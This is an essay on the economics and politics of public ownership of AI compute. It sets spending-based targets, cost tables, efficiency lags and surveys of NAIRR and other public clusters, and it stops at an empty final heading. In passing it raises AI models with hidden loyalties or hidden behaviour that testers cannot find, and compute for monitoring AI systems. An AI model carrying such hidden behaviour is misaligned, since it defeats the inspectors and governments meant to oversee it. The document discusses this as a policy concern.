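The case for the benchmark needs four premises and a conclusion:

1. Money now measures command over labour. An employer with twice the payroll can direct about twice as much work.
2. As AI takes over more work, command over labour will come to depend on compute.
3. Public budgets give society much of its present weight against private wealth.
4. Society should keep about as much weight as it has now.
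5. The public should therefore hold about the same share of compute as it now has of spending.

Suppose a country has 100 workers, 17 paid by the government and 83 by companies. The companies then build data centres whose AI does the work of another 900 people. The government still has its 17 workers, but its share of the country's work has fallen from 17% to 1.7%. To restore its old share, the government would need 17% of the computing power, enough to do the work of 153 people.

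Economic theory gives some support to the idea that compute could replace payroll as the measure of command over labour. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) studied the long-run effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would allow compute to do all economically valuable work. Wages would then settle at the value of the compute needed to do the same work. For example, if a chip rents for $3 an hour and can do the work of 15 people, nobody has a reason to pay a person more than 20 cents an hour for that work. The stock of chips can keep growing much faster than the population, so labour's share of national income would fall towards zero.

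Restrepo's result describes an economy after AGI, and even then people might still do some of the work that growth does not depend on. The result is also about income, and a society in which all income came from compute might still divide the compute or the income in many ways.

The premise that society should keep its present level of influence is a value judgement. Someone who thinks the American government is already too large would reject it, and someone who wants a bigger welfare state would aim higher. The premise is appealing because it is neutral between these views and requires only that a change in technology not shift society's influence by accident.

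### 36% or 17%

In the US national accounts, federal, state and local governments together spend roughly 36% of gross domestic product (GDP). Government consumption and investment, which includes spending on teachers' pay, warships and roads, is only about 17% of GDP. Most of the difference is transfers, such as pensions, and interest on the public debt. The government decides who receives a pension but leaves the pensioner to choose what to buy with it.

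The 17% figure is better for an argument about command over labour, because it measures the work that governments direct. It is also close to the government's share of employment, about one American worker in seven. The 36% figure suits someone who thinks that society's weight comes largely from redistribution. But if governments held 36% of compute and used all of it themselves, they would direct twice as large a share of AI work as they now direct of human work. To copy the present arrangement, they would have to pass about half of their compute on to households, as they do with money.

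Public spending is also scattered among thousands of state and local governments, which often disagree with Washington. Giving a single federal agency 17% of the country's compute would concentrate power much more than the same share of spending does today. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) suggests having local or regional bodies own computing facilities, as some of them own water and electricity utilities.

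The benchmark makes less sense for countries with few data centres. A government that accounts for half of national spending could quite cheaply buy half of the country's small stock of compute, but it could still do little to counterbalance American companies. For such a country, the relevant total is all the compute its economy uses, including what its firms rent abroad.

### What the public share would cost

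Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, put company spending at $670 billion for 2026, about 2% of US GDP. If companies spend P, the public has to spend sP/(1 − s) to get a share s of all new capacity. For a 36% share, this is 0.36 × $670 billion / 0.64, or $377 billion a year.

| Public share of new capacity | Public spending per year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
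| 17% | $137 billion | 0.4% |
| 36% | $377 billion | 1.1% |

These sums are on top of what the companies spend. If governments instead took over part of the $670 billion programme, the same shares would cost $114 billion and $241 billion, and the companies would have less capacity than they planned.

Congress currently manages a research and development portfolio of $200 billion, according to *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. The 17% target would cost about two-thirds as much as that, and the 36% target nearly twice as much. These amounts are about 1% and 3% of all American government spending. A country that thinks its political balance is at stake could afford them, though they would be very expensive for a research programme.

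The estimates could be too high or too low. They include some company spending on things other than AI and on sites abroad, which makes them too high. But companies have raised their spending plans since June. The targets would cost $150 billion and $411 billion if they were based on $730 billion, the middle of the range that the four largest spenders had announced by the end of October. Electricity and staff would cost extra. Additional public demand could also raise chip prices if factories can't make many more chips, in which case governments would partly be paying to outbid companies for the same supply.

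A government would also have to pay every year to maintain its share. In August 2026, the chip analyst Dylan Patel projected on the Dwarkesh Podcast that capital spending on the AI build-out would total $11 trillion from 2024 to 2029, about $5 trillion of it borrowed. To keep pace over the whole period, a government would need about $2.3 trillion for a 17% share and $6.2 trillion for 36%. Patel expects the companies' borrowing alone to raise interest rates. Governments that borrowed to buy chips would add to the upward pressure on rates while paying those higher rates on their own debts.

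### New chips and old chips

A share of new capacity is different from a share of the existing stock. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. To reach 36% of the stock immediately by buying new capacity, governments would have needed another 11 million, more than twice what Google owned. Even 17% would have taken about 4.1 million, more than Epoch AI estimates OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were using together.

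Buying a share s of each year's new chips is slower but more realistic. If the public starts with nothing and the total stock multiplies by g each year, then after n years the public owns s(1 − 1/gⁿ) of the stock. The table shows the results for a government that buys 36% of new capacity, ignoring chips that wear out.

| Growth of the total stock | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
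| Triples each year | 24% | 32% | 35% |
| Doubles each year | 18% | 27% | 32% |
| Grows by a quarter each year | 7% | 13% | 18% |

The world's stock tripled in 2025, so the top row is close to recent experience. Spending has grown quickly too. The research institute Data & Society (2026) put the five largest technology firms' investment in AI and data centres at about $342 billion in 2025, with $670 billion expected for 2026.

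While the stock of chips is growing this fast, nearly all of it is new, and a government that starts late can catch up within two or three years if it can pay. If the boom ends, catching up will take much longer, because a few companies will already own most of the chips and few new ones will be for sale. Much of the case for starting early therefore depends on the chance that growth will slow.

The public share could shrink even after reaching the target. In the *All Watched Over* discussion, Barak argued that people can choose how much autonomy to give AI and what goals to pursue. A reader objected that a balanced world would still be unstable, because the pursuit of power compounds. A company can use its chips to earn money and buy more chips, while a public hospital uses them to treat patients. To maintain the public share, a legislature would have to approve funding every year, and it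 could let the share lapse in any year.

### Other targets

Instead of using the spending benchmark, a society worried about concentrated compute could, for example, aim for parity with the largest company. Google owned about 5 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a public body that added another 5 million would have had 20% of the enlarged stock. Amazon has the largest spending plan for 2026, at $220 billion, and matching it would buy about a quarter of new capacity.

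Parity has the advantage that the public share it requires rises as private compute becomes more concentrated. If five companies of equal size hold all private compute, the public needs a sixth of the total to match each of them. With two companies it needs a third, and with one it needs half. The spending benchmark stays the same in all three cases, although the danger is much greater with one company than with five. But parity is a weak defence if companies can combine their resources, as Anthropic and SpaceXAI did when one leased the other's data centres.

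Some people want only a useful minimum of public compute. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press called for "some meaningful supply" that no company controls. Existing programmes are very small compared with the industry. According to an article in Lawfare, the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers computing time, provides about as much computing power as 5,000 H100 chips. OpenAI was using about 350 times as much at the end of 2025.

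The minimum public share depends on what the public compute is for. Suppose public inspectors want to use AI to check what other AI systems do. If checking takes a tenth as much compute as the original work, then checking everything takes about 9% of all compute, and checking one piece of work in ten takes less than 1%. But in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak raises the possibility that monitoring will need more compute than the work itself, in which case even checking a thorough sample would take a lot of compute. Nobody knows yet what the ratio of checking to original work will be for the systems that matter most.

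Barak's own aim is for law-abiding users to have much more compute than dangerous ones. Private companies that obey the law count towards this, so a country could meet the aim with no public compute, which makes it a poor safeguard against the companies themselves. An executive secretly planning to seize power would count as law-abiding until somebody found out. The aim also does not address firms that gain political influence by legal means.

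A bare majority might not be enough for Barak's purpose either, because defenders may need more resources than attackers. Barak has suggested that 5,000 biologists working on defence would have a good chance against 50 trying to do as much damage as possible. Some critics think the worst biological weapons could require well over a hundred defenders for each attacker. At a ratio of 100 to 1, defending against attackers with 1% of the world's compute would take roughly all the rest.

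### A fixed fraction for safety

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak also proposes that a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute always go to safety research, monitoring and measures that limit harm. This proposal is easy to confuse with the spending benchmark.

Barak does not expect developers to have time to build an AI that can do expert research, have it work out how to make AI safe, and only then release powerful systems. Abilities improve unevenly and many companies compete, so AI will already be in use throughout the economy by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists. Barak also doubts that a single insight will solve the problem, because safety needs many layers of ordinary engineering, some of which take years to put in place. Reserving a fixed fraction of compute for safety would instead make safety work grow in step with everything else. If a developer reserved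 10% and grew from one million chips to three million, its chips for safety would increase from 100,000 to 300,000.

Barak does not say what fraction of compute should go to safety research. The rule governs how compute is used, not who owns it, so a company could own every chip in the country and still comply, and government ownership of half the chips would not guarantee compliance. The rule would also be hard to enforce. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak notes that safety research can be difficult to tell apart from research on making AI more capable, so a developer could meet its quota partly by relabelling existing work.

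### Taxes, force and law

The example of the 100 workers leaves out the possibility of renting. If the government still collected enough tax to buy 17% of the country's output, and AI companies sold to anyone who could pay, it could rent 17% of the AI workers without owning any chips. Public spending would keep its value in the new economy, as it did when factories replaced workshops. A defender of the benchmark has to explain why having the money to rent AI workers would no longer be enough.

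One possible reason for a large public share is that governments might run short of revenue. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out on his podcast that payroll and personal income taxes provide more than 80% of US federal revenue, and corporate income tax less than 10%. Revenue from the larger source would fall if AI replaced workers. But he added that a country can tax the data centres on its territory. Tradable permits for compute are another option. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* reports that the economic companion to Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI development, describes a permit system that would capture a large share of the wealth AI creates. Lost revenue is therefore a reason to change the tax system, and it supports public ownership only if companies are already strong enough to block new taxes.

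A better reason is that the most valuable AI might not be for sale. Dylan Patel argued on the podcast that a developer will stop serving even very profitable customers once it can earn more by using the same compute itself, for example to improve its next model. Even a well-funded government could then lack access, unless it already had computing capacity or could legally compel a sale. The benchmark makes most sense in that situation, but it has not happened on a large scale, and the leading developers still sell access to most of their models.

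Spending may also be the wrong measure of government power. The United States spends only about 3% of GDP on defence, yet no American company could resist its armed forces. Courts cost far less and can still order the richest company in the country to change its behaviour. If so, governments could lose most of their share of the economy's work and remain in charge.

That is true while people enforce the law. If AI comes to run weapons, police records and tax collection, force and law will depend on compute as well. But this reply supports a different target from 17% or 36%. A state would need secure control of the systems that its courts, police and armed forces rely on. Those systems might use a few per cent of national compute, and having 36% used for something else would not make up for losing them.

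Tying the target to GDP has a further problem. In *All Watched Over*, Barak doubts whether concepts such as productivity and GDP will still make sense after AGI. If they don't, governments could keep today's percentage as a convention, but it would no longer track anything.

### Owning and regulating

Governments already have ways to control compute they don't own. Another article in Tech Policy Press lists equity stakes, subsidies, large purchases, export controls and national-security vetoes, and argues that in this sense the nationalisation of AI has already begun. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. A Senate bill would make certain AI companies transfer half of their equity to a public fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*.

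These powers are considerable, but most of them only let a government stop an activity or collect money from it. A regulator that closes a data centre does not gain the use of it, and if hospitals and payrolls depend on that data centre, closing it would hurt the public as well as the owner. A company that knows this can defy a threat of closure. A public body with its own computing capacity could make the threat more credible, because it could move essential services to its own machines before closing the data centre. It could also investigate a company's models without having to ask for the use of the company's chips.

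Equity is a poor substitute for this purpose. A public fund with half the shares would receive half the dividends, which could replace lost taxes. But its ability to direct any of the computing would depend on its voting rights and on how far its managers wanted to interfere.

The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* argues that officials should use AI tools but not develop their own, because whoever was in power would decide which sources the model relied on and which values it reflected. This objection is stronger against a government model than against government-owned chips. A public body could rent out computing capacity or give it to universities without choosing any model's sources or values, although it would still decide who got access.

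### Paying too early

AI does only a small part of the economy's work today, so a government that bought 36% of new capacity now might have little use for it. Better chips would also soon outclass the hardware it bought.

Under the argument for the benchmark, the government can reach its full share of compute gradually. Let a be the share of all work that AI does, G the government's share of human work, and c the government's share of compute. The government's share of all work is then (1 − a)G + ac, which is a(G − c) less than it was before AI. If AI does 2% of the work and the government has no compute, the government's share of all work falls from 17% to 16.7%, a drop too small to notice. If AI does half the work, it falls to 8.5%.

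Suppose a society is willing to lose one percentage point and no more. The share of compute it needs then rises as AI spreads:

| Work done by AI | Public share needed, starting from 17% | Public share needed, starting from 36% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | None |
| 10% | 7% | 26% |
| 25% | 13% | 32% |
| 50% | 15% | 34% |

A gradual target would save a great deal of money in the early years, but a government would have to notice how fast *a* is rising and then build in time. This would be hard because nobody measures the share of work that AI does, and a data centre needs land, power and chips that others may have reserved. A government could reduce the risk of building too late, at moderate cost, by securing sites and electricity, or options to buy capacity, before it needs the chips.

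### Whether less would do

The comparison changes when the other owners are rivals. If five equal companies share the private part, a public share of 17% makes the public about as large an owner as each of them. At 36%, each company has about 13%, and the public has nearly three times as much as any of them. That might be reassuring if the companies were likely to act together, but otherwise it would make the government the dominant holder of compute and give it opportunities to abuse that position.

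A smaller public share could therefore protect society well enough while several strong companies compete, provided that it covers the state's essential systems and gives inspectors the computing power they need. The share would have to rise if the companies merged or one of them pulled far ahead, which is also when a government would find it hardest to buy chips. Expecting the AI industry to end up with one or two firms is a reason to want a large public share early, but if five or ten firms are expected, it is hard to see the benefit of raising it from 17% to 34%.

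## Why a share of the chips is not an equal share of capability

The targets discussed so far, including the spending benchmark, count chips. But how much capability an owner gets from a chip also depends on how well they use it. A public body that trained a model with last year's methods would get a weaker model than a frontier developer using current methods on the same hardware.

### Effective compute

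Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods run on it. If a new method trains an equally good model with a third of the operations, 1,000 chips can do what 3,000 did before, and the owner's effective compute has tripled. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers measure efficiency by how far the training compute needed for a fixed level of ability has fallen. "Methods" includes data, which may account for most of the efficiency gains.

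The simplest way to estimate the rate is to compare models of different ages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as the much older GPT-3 and did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI uses comparisons like this to estimate a gain of two to five times a year. These estimates are noisy because few models have known training compute and any single test soon becomes too easy.

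Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round the second problem by putting many tests on one scale. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, then gave each model an ability and each test a difficulty so that the two together predicted the scores. They related ability to training compute with the equation

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's ability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is how much ability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share the same methods and differ in compute, so compute should explain the differences in ability. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer with unchanged methods would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times, as much compute to get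 the same improvement.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because k is. The Llama 2 family alone gives a rate of 4, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer design that language models use, probably total less than tenfold. Overall progress could still have been fast if most of the gain came from data.

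The rate may also have changed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text after pretraining, before any further training. Their prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Improvement in the measured capabilities of finished models has not sped up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

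Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. At 40% of peak speed, 30,000 H100s could do that many operations in about three months, and the US government's El Capitan supercomputer could do them in about two. A rich government therefore already has enough chips for such a training run but lacks the methods.

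Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent, because developers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips.

### What a lag costs

Suppose a public body holds 30% of the chips and companies hold 70%. The companies use the latest methods, and the public body is a year behind. If methods become six times more efficient each year, the public body's chips are worth 0.30/6 = 0.05 against the companies' 0.70, so its effective share is 0.05/0.75, or about 7%. If it is six months behind, the divisor is the square root of six and its effective share is about 15%. With a one-year lag, it would need 72% of the chips to have an effective share of 30%.

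| Efficiency gain per year | Effective share, six months behind | Effective share, one year behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 23% | 18% |
| 6× | 15% | 7% |
| 10× | 12% | 4% |
| 50× | 6% | 1% |

Ability rises only with the logarithm of compute, so a 7% share is less of a handicap than it sounds. The public body has a fourteenth of the companies' effective compute. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, a fourteenfold difference corresponds to about 0.44 units of ability, and the best models improve by 0.55 units a year. The public body's best model would therefore be about ten months behind a model that all the companies trained together. In practice the companies compete, and if five equal companies share the 70%, the public body has more than a third as much effective compute as each of them.

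Effective compute also measures training, and much public work would be inference, so the 7% figure doesn't give the public share of that work. If old and new models need the same number of chips per copy, a public body with 30% of the chips can run 30% of the copies. With last year's model, it can do close to 30% of the work on tasks that model does well, but none of the work on tasks that only the newest model can do.

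The example also treats the lag as fixed, although followers can learn from leaders. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on an index of ability in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150. Its estimated training compute was about an eleventh of GPT-5's, though the GPT-5 estimate is speculative. One shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a better one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute.

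*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At those rates, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute could match today's best model in 13 to 20 months. The estimate is shaky because the rates for different levels of ability ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold.

The public body is also at a disadvantage because many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. A smaller owner could copy every method the leader uses and still gain less from them. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger.

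The leading companies may also be speeding up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from an investigation by METR that Anthropic had apparently crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. If companies made two years of progress in one, a one-year lag would be a 36-fold disadvantage, and the public share in the example would fall to about 1%.

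### Staff, data and power

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research. A public body needs people who can do both. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

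If the public body had 30 chips for every 70 held by the companies, and equally good staff in equal numbers, it would improve its methods 68% as fast as they do. With a tenth of the staff, it would improve them only 19% as fast. The exponents are rough, but under this formula a government that spent its whole budget on hardware would fall further behind each year. AI can do some of the labour, but this helps a public body only if it has access to a good model.

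Training data costs a lot too. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, including on practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for those that work. Governments have health, tax and court records that companies lack. If privacy law allows their use, these records could improve a model for public services, but they would do little for its programming ability.

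Electricity can take longer to arrange than chips, and a million chips like those in Colossus would need about 1,500 megawatts. Chips also eventually fail or become uneconomic to run as newer ones appear. If that takes five years, an owner has to replace a fifth of its stock every year just to maintain its capacity, while its competitors expand.

### One large cluster or many small ones

Developers train a large model by dividing the work among thousands of chips. Training takes many thousands of steps, and the chips must combine their results before starting the next one. One slow link delays all the chips, so developers put them close together and connect them with very fast networks. Training would be much slower if the same chips were scattered among ordinary data centres.

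The size of the public share also matters. Even if the National AI Research Resource's 5,000 H100-equivalents were in a single cluster running at 40% of peak speed, they would take 19 months to do 10²⁶ operations. If methods become six times more efficient each year, a developer using the latest ones could by then get the same result with about a seventeenth of the compute.

Inference is easy to split up, because separate copies of a model don't need to communicate. A country could divide 30,000 chips equally among 100 universities and still run 1,000 copies of a model that needs 30 chips. Small experiments, tests of finished models and most scientific uses of AI can also run on separate clusters. Reinforcement learning can be only partly split up, since many sites can generate attempts at a task but one cluster usually has to update the model.

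### Using somebody else's model

Instead of training its own model, a public body can license one from a company or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights (the numbers that training produces). Copying the weights costs almost nothing. The public body's lag is therefore the age of the best model it can get, however far behind its own researchers are.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of how far such models trail closed ones:

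| Ability measured | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Spatial reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The gap in general ability between open and closed models may be larger than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from faulty copies of open models run by outside providers. None of these comparisons include the models that developers have but haven't released.

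A model only a few months behind can still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

Open models are still good enough to be useful for ordinary work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. A public body with 30% of the chips could use such a model to run about 30% of the copies, each some months behind the best models.

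This reply to the lag calculation is convincing for inference, but it leaves the public dependent on whoever publishes the weights. Z.ai and Moonshot, the developers of GLM and Kimi, are Chinese companies, and a government might worry about hidden behaviour in their models that its testers can't find. The companies could also stop publishing weights. A licence for a closed model can remove the lag entirely, but the supplier sets the terms, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how those terms can become a problem. Public chips help because a supplier can't remotely switch off a copy that runs on a government's own isolated machines, though it can withhold the next version.

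### Which public purposes can wait

A lag behind the latest models matters least for public services. A model that can answer questions about benefits or translate letters to a hospital doesn't get worse when a better one appears. For this work, reliability and the number of copies running matter more than having the latest model, and a government can spread the chips over many sites.

Much scientific research can use a model that is six months old. A biologist may need a long allocation of computing time more than a slightly better model. But researchers who study the newest AI systems need access to those systems and enough chips to experiment on them, because an older open model may lack the behaviour they want to study.

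To audit a model, inspectors also need a legal right of access first, because no amount of public compute lets them examine weights that a company keeps secret. They can use somewhat older AI of their own for routine checks, such as whether a model gives dangerous instructions. Older AI is riskier for finding hidden loyalties, because discovering one six months after an army has adopted the model may be too late.

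Defenders can rely on a model that is behind the best one only when their opponents' models are behind too. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Criminals and public-sector defenders can download that model on the same day. But the defenders would be months behind a rival state or a company with a better closed model, and a few thousand chips running the best model might protect them better than many more running an old one.

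## Computers that governments build and run

A public body needs chips to run even a slightly older model, and the most direct way to get them is to buy a computer. Governments paid for many of the first supercomputers, mostly for defence and science, and several have now started programmes for AI. The best-known American one is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). New York State has Empire AI, California has a law providing for a cluster called CalCompute, the European Union is setting up AI Factories, and Britain has its own AI Research Resource. These programmes mainly help researchers and local industry, and they are tiny compared with the private holdings they might someday have to balance.

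### From a budget vote to a researcher's login

CalCompute, California's planned public cloud computing cluster, has stalled for lack of funding. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) calls for a 14-member consortium to design the cluster, but that part of the law takes effect only when legislators fund it. They had not done so by May 2026, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, a campaign group. The design is due on 1 January 2027, and in August 2026 the official register entry, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, listed no report.

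When legislators don't pay, private donors may take their place, though they can also stop giving. An outside group has asked for donations on a crowdfunding page, Manifund's *CalCompute Framework Report Research Funding*, so that it can write California's report itself. A bill in the US House of Representatives would give NAIRR a permanent legal basis but no new money. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR* reports that federal agencies and companies would support it through donations. The Computing Research Association objected to an arrangement like this in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025), arguing that if Congress provided nothing, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which runs NAIRR, would have to cut its other work to pay for it, and that donors were unlikely to make up the difference.

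An agency that has the money for computers must still find a seller. Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who worked on government supercomputers before moving to the AI industry, notes that America's national laboratories rely on companies such as IBM and HPE to build their machines, and he defends this arrangement in *A critique of the call for public AI*. When a government buys chips, the public owns them, which is much safer than renting. But Nvidia's chips need its CUDA software, as Davies and Vipra point out, so Nvidia keeps some influence over machines it has sold.

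The machine also needs a building and electricity. At Colossus's ratio of power to chips, 10,000 chips need about 15 megawatts. New York put Empire AI's computing centre at the University at Buffalo, where hydropower is plentiful. Sitaraman and Parek (2025) add in *The Global Rise of Public AI* that the site spreads the economic benefits beyond New York City. California's law calls for the consortium to try to place CalCompute within the University of California. A host university has physical possession of the chips, so the government that paid for them depends on its agreement with the host.

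Governments often hire others to run their computers. The contractor UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For NAIRR, NSF is paying the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to coordinate suppliers, run a national website for applicants and support users, none of which involves buying chips (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). An earlier NSF grant paid the same centre to help researchers use Nvidia's cloud, so public money supported the use of privately owned computers (Bruch 2024, *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*).

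Researchers then apply for time. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at NAIRR. Applicants submit a proposal of up to three pages, which must involve AI and state how much computing the project needs and why. At least two reviewers assess each proposal, and reviews take place about once a month. A committee then matches successful projects to machines and may give them less time than they requested. The decision can take three months, and setting up the account can take another one to three weeks. Researchers must use their time within a year and publish what they produce.

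These rules determine which members of the public benefit. ALCF's *NAIRR Program* lists universities, non-profits, government agencies and small businesses with federal grants among those eligible. A city could apply to study how well AI answers questions about benefits, but it couldn't count on NAIRR to run a permanent benefits service. Officials can also change the priorities. Cancer treatment and climate were on the 2024 list but were no longer there by January 2026. AI security remained a priority, and projects outside the listed areas could still apply.

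Companies take part in the allocation too. NAIRR's matching committee includes a representative of every organisation that supplies computing, although applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask that the other suppliers not see their applications. In January 2026 the programme listed the clouds of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause". The companies may have given all the time they had promised, and the public had no right to demand more. ALCF had warned that suppliers would drop out as projects used up their contributions.

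A supercomputer's chips need replacing after a few years. NAIRR's January 2026 list still included 472 V100s, a model that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Legislatures tend to fund a supercomputer as a single project, and its share of the world's compute shrinks as companies keep buying chips. The world's stock of compute tripled in 2025, so a programme that bought nothing that year lost two-thirds of its share, even if all its chips still worked. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* finds that the number of researchers who need these machines and the cost of hardware are "outpacing public investment". Davies and Vipra recommend that governments commit money for the long term and stay flexible about what to buy with it.

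### Five programmes compared

| Programme | Legal basis | Money | Chips | Users and allocation | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (United States) | 2023 executive order, since revoked; no statute of its own yet | $35 million for operations over five years; $100 million for regional hubs; donations | About 1,360 H100-class chips and 900 A100s at federally funded centres, plus company clouds | US-based researchers and teachers; peer review | Moving from pilot to permanent programme |
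| Empire AI (New York) | State budget, 2024 | More than $400 million at launch, from the state and private partners | Few public details | Member universities, under the consortium's rules | Operating |
| CalCompute (California) | Senate Bill 53, 2025 | None by May 2026 | None | For the consortium to propose | Waiting for money |
| AI Factories (European Union) | EuroHPC regulation of 2021, amended in 2024 | About €7 billion for all of EuroHPC, 2021–2027 | Nine new supercomputers planned | Researchers, public bodies and companies; free, by application | 19 sites chosen by October 2025; construction continuing |
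| AI Research Resource (UK) | Government spending programme; no statute of its own | £225 million for its largest machine | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s in Bristol and about 1,000 Intel chips in Cambridge | British researchers and some companies, by application | Operating; target of twentyfold growth by 2030 |

NAIRR has continued through a change of government without a law of its own. President Biden ordered the pilot in 2023, and it opened in January 2024. President Trump later repealed the order, as Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025) recounts, but NSF kept the pilot going. In June 2026 the House science committee voted 29 to 0 to approve the CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR in law. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) showed no further action by September. NSF says the pilot has supported over 800 research projects and has more than 25 private-sector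 partners.

NSF has also promised $100 million for regional hubs, starting with ten, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026). States, universities, companies and philanthropists are to run them together. At about $35,000 per chip, which is what the hardware in Colossus cost, the whole $100 million would buy fewer than 3,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff.

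The European programme is much larger. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, shares supercomputers across borders, and the AI Factories are its newer branch for AI. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, report that the planned machines would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity. Companies can use EuroHPC for free if they agree to publish their results. The AI Factories also serve start-ups and established industries, partly to help Europe catch up commercially.

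### Beside private holdings

Nagar and Eaves calculated in August 2025 that NAIRR supplied 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which they equated with about 5,000 H100s. Their conversion implies a slower version of the chip. At the usual 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, the same capacity equals about 3,800 H100s.

If NAIRR had 5,000 H100-equivalents, its capacity was 0.3% of the 1.74 million OpenAI was using in December 2025. But the NAIRR figure is from August, four months earlier, and OpenAI was growing fast. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled at a steady rate over the year, it had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August, and NAIRR had about 0.5% of that amount.

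The January 2026 chip list allows a comparison between closer dates. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, and most of the other chips on the list are even slower. The federally funded chips come to a little under 2,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.1% of OpenAI's compute a month earlier. This total excludes the company clouds, whose contribution is hard to convert into chips. Whichever figure is used, one company had at least 200 times as much compute as the main American programme for researchers.

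NAIRR also divides its capacity among many projects. Bruch (2026) counts about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, or 360 a year. If each used its allocation for a full year, 5,000 H100s would provide about 14 each. Running at 40% of peak speed, 14 H100s can do about 1.8 × 10²³ operations in a year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, would take over 500 years. Fourteen H100s are enough for a good experiment on a small model or a test of somebody else's large one.

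The other public programmes are also small compared with private computing. Isambard-AI, Britain's machine in Bristol, has about as much capacity as Nagar and Eaves estimate for all of NAIRR. If Britain meets its target of twentyfold growth, it will have somewhat over 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2030, fewer than xAI had in a single cluster in March 2025. EuroHPC's budget averages €1 billion a year. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together now spend that much in about half a day.

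NSF's two awards of August and September 2026 total $135 million. Even the cheaper version of the spending benchmark, 17% of new capacity, would cost American governments about $137 billion a year, a thousand times as much. A country that wanted to meet the benchmark could use these programmes' application forms and technical staff, but it would have to build almost all the capacity from scratch.

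### Public clusters and national income

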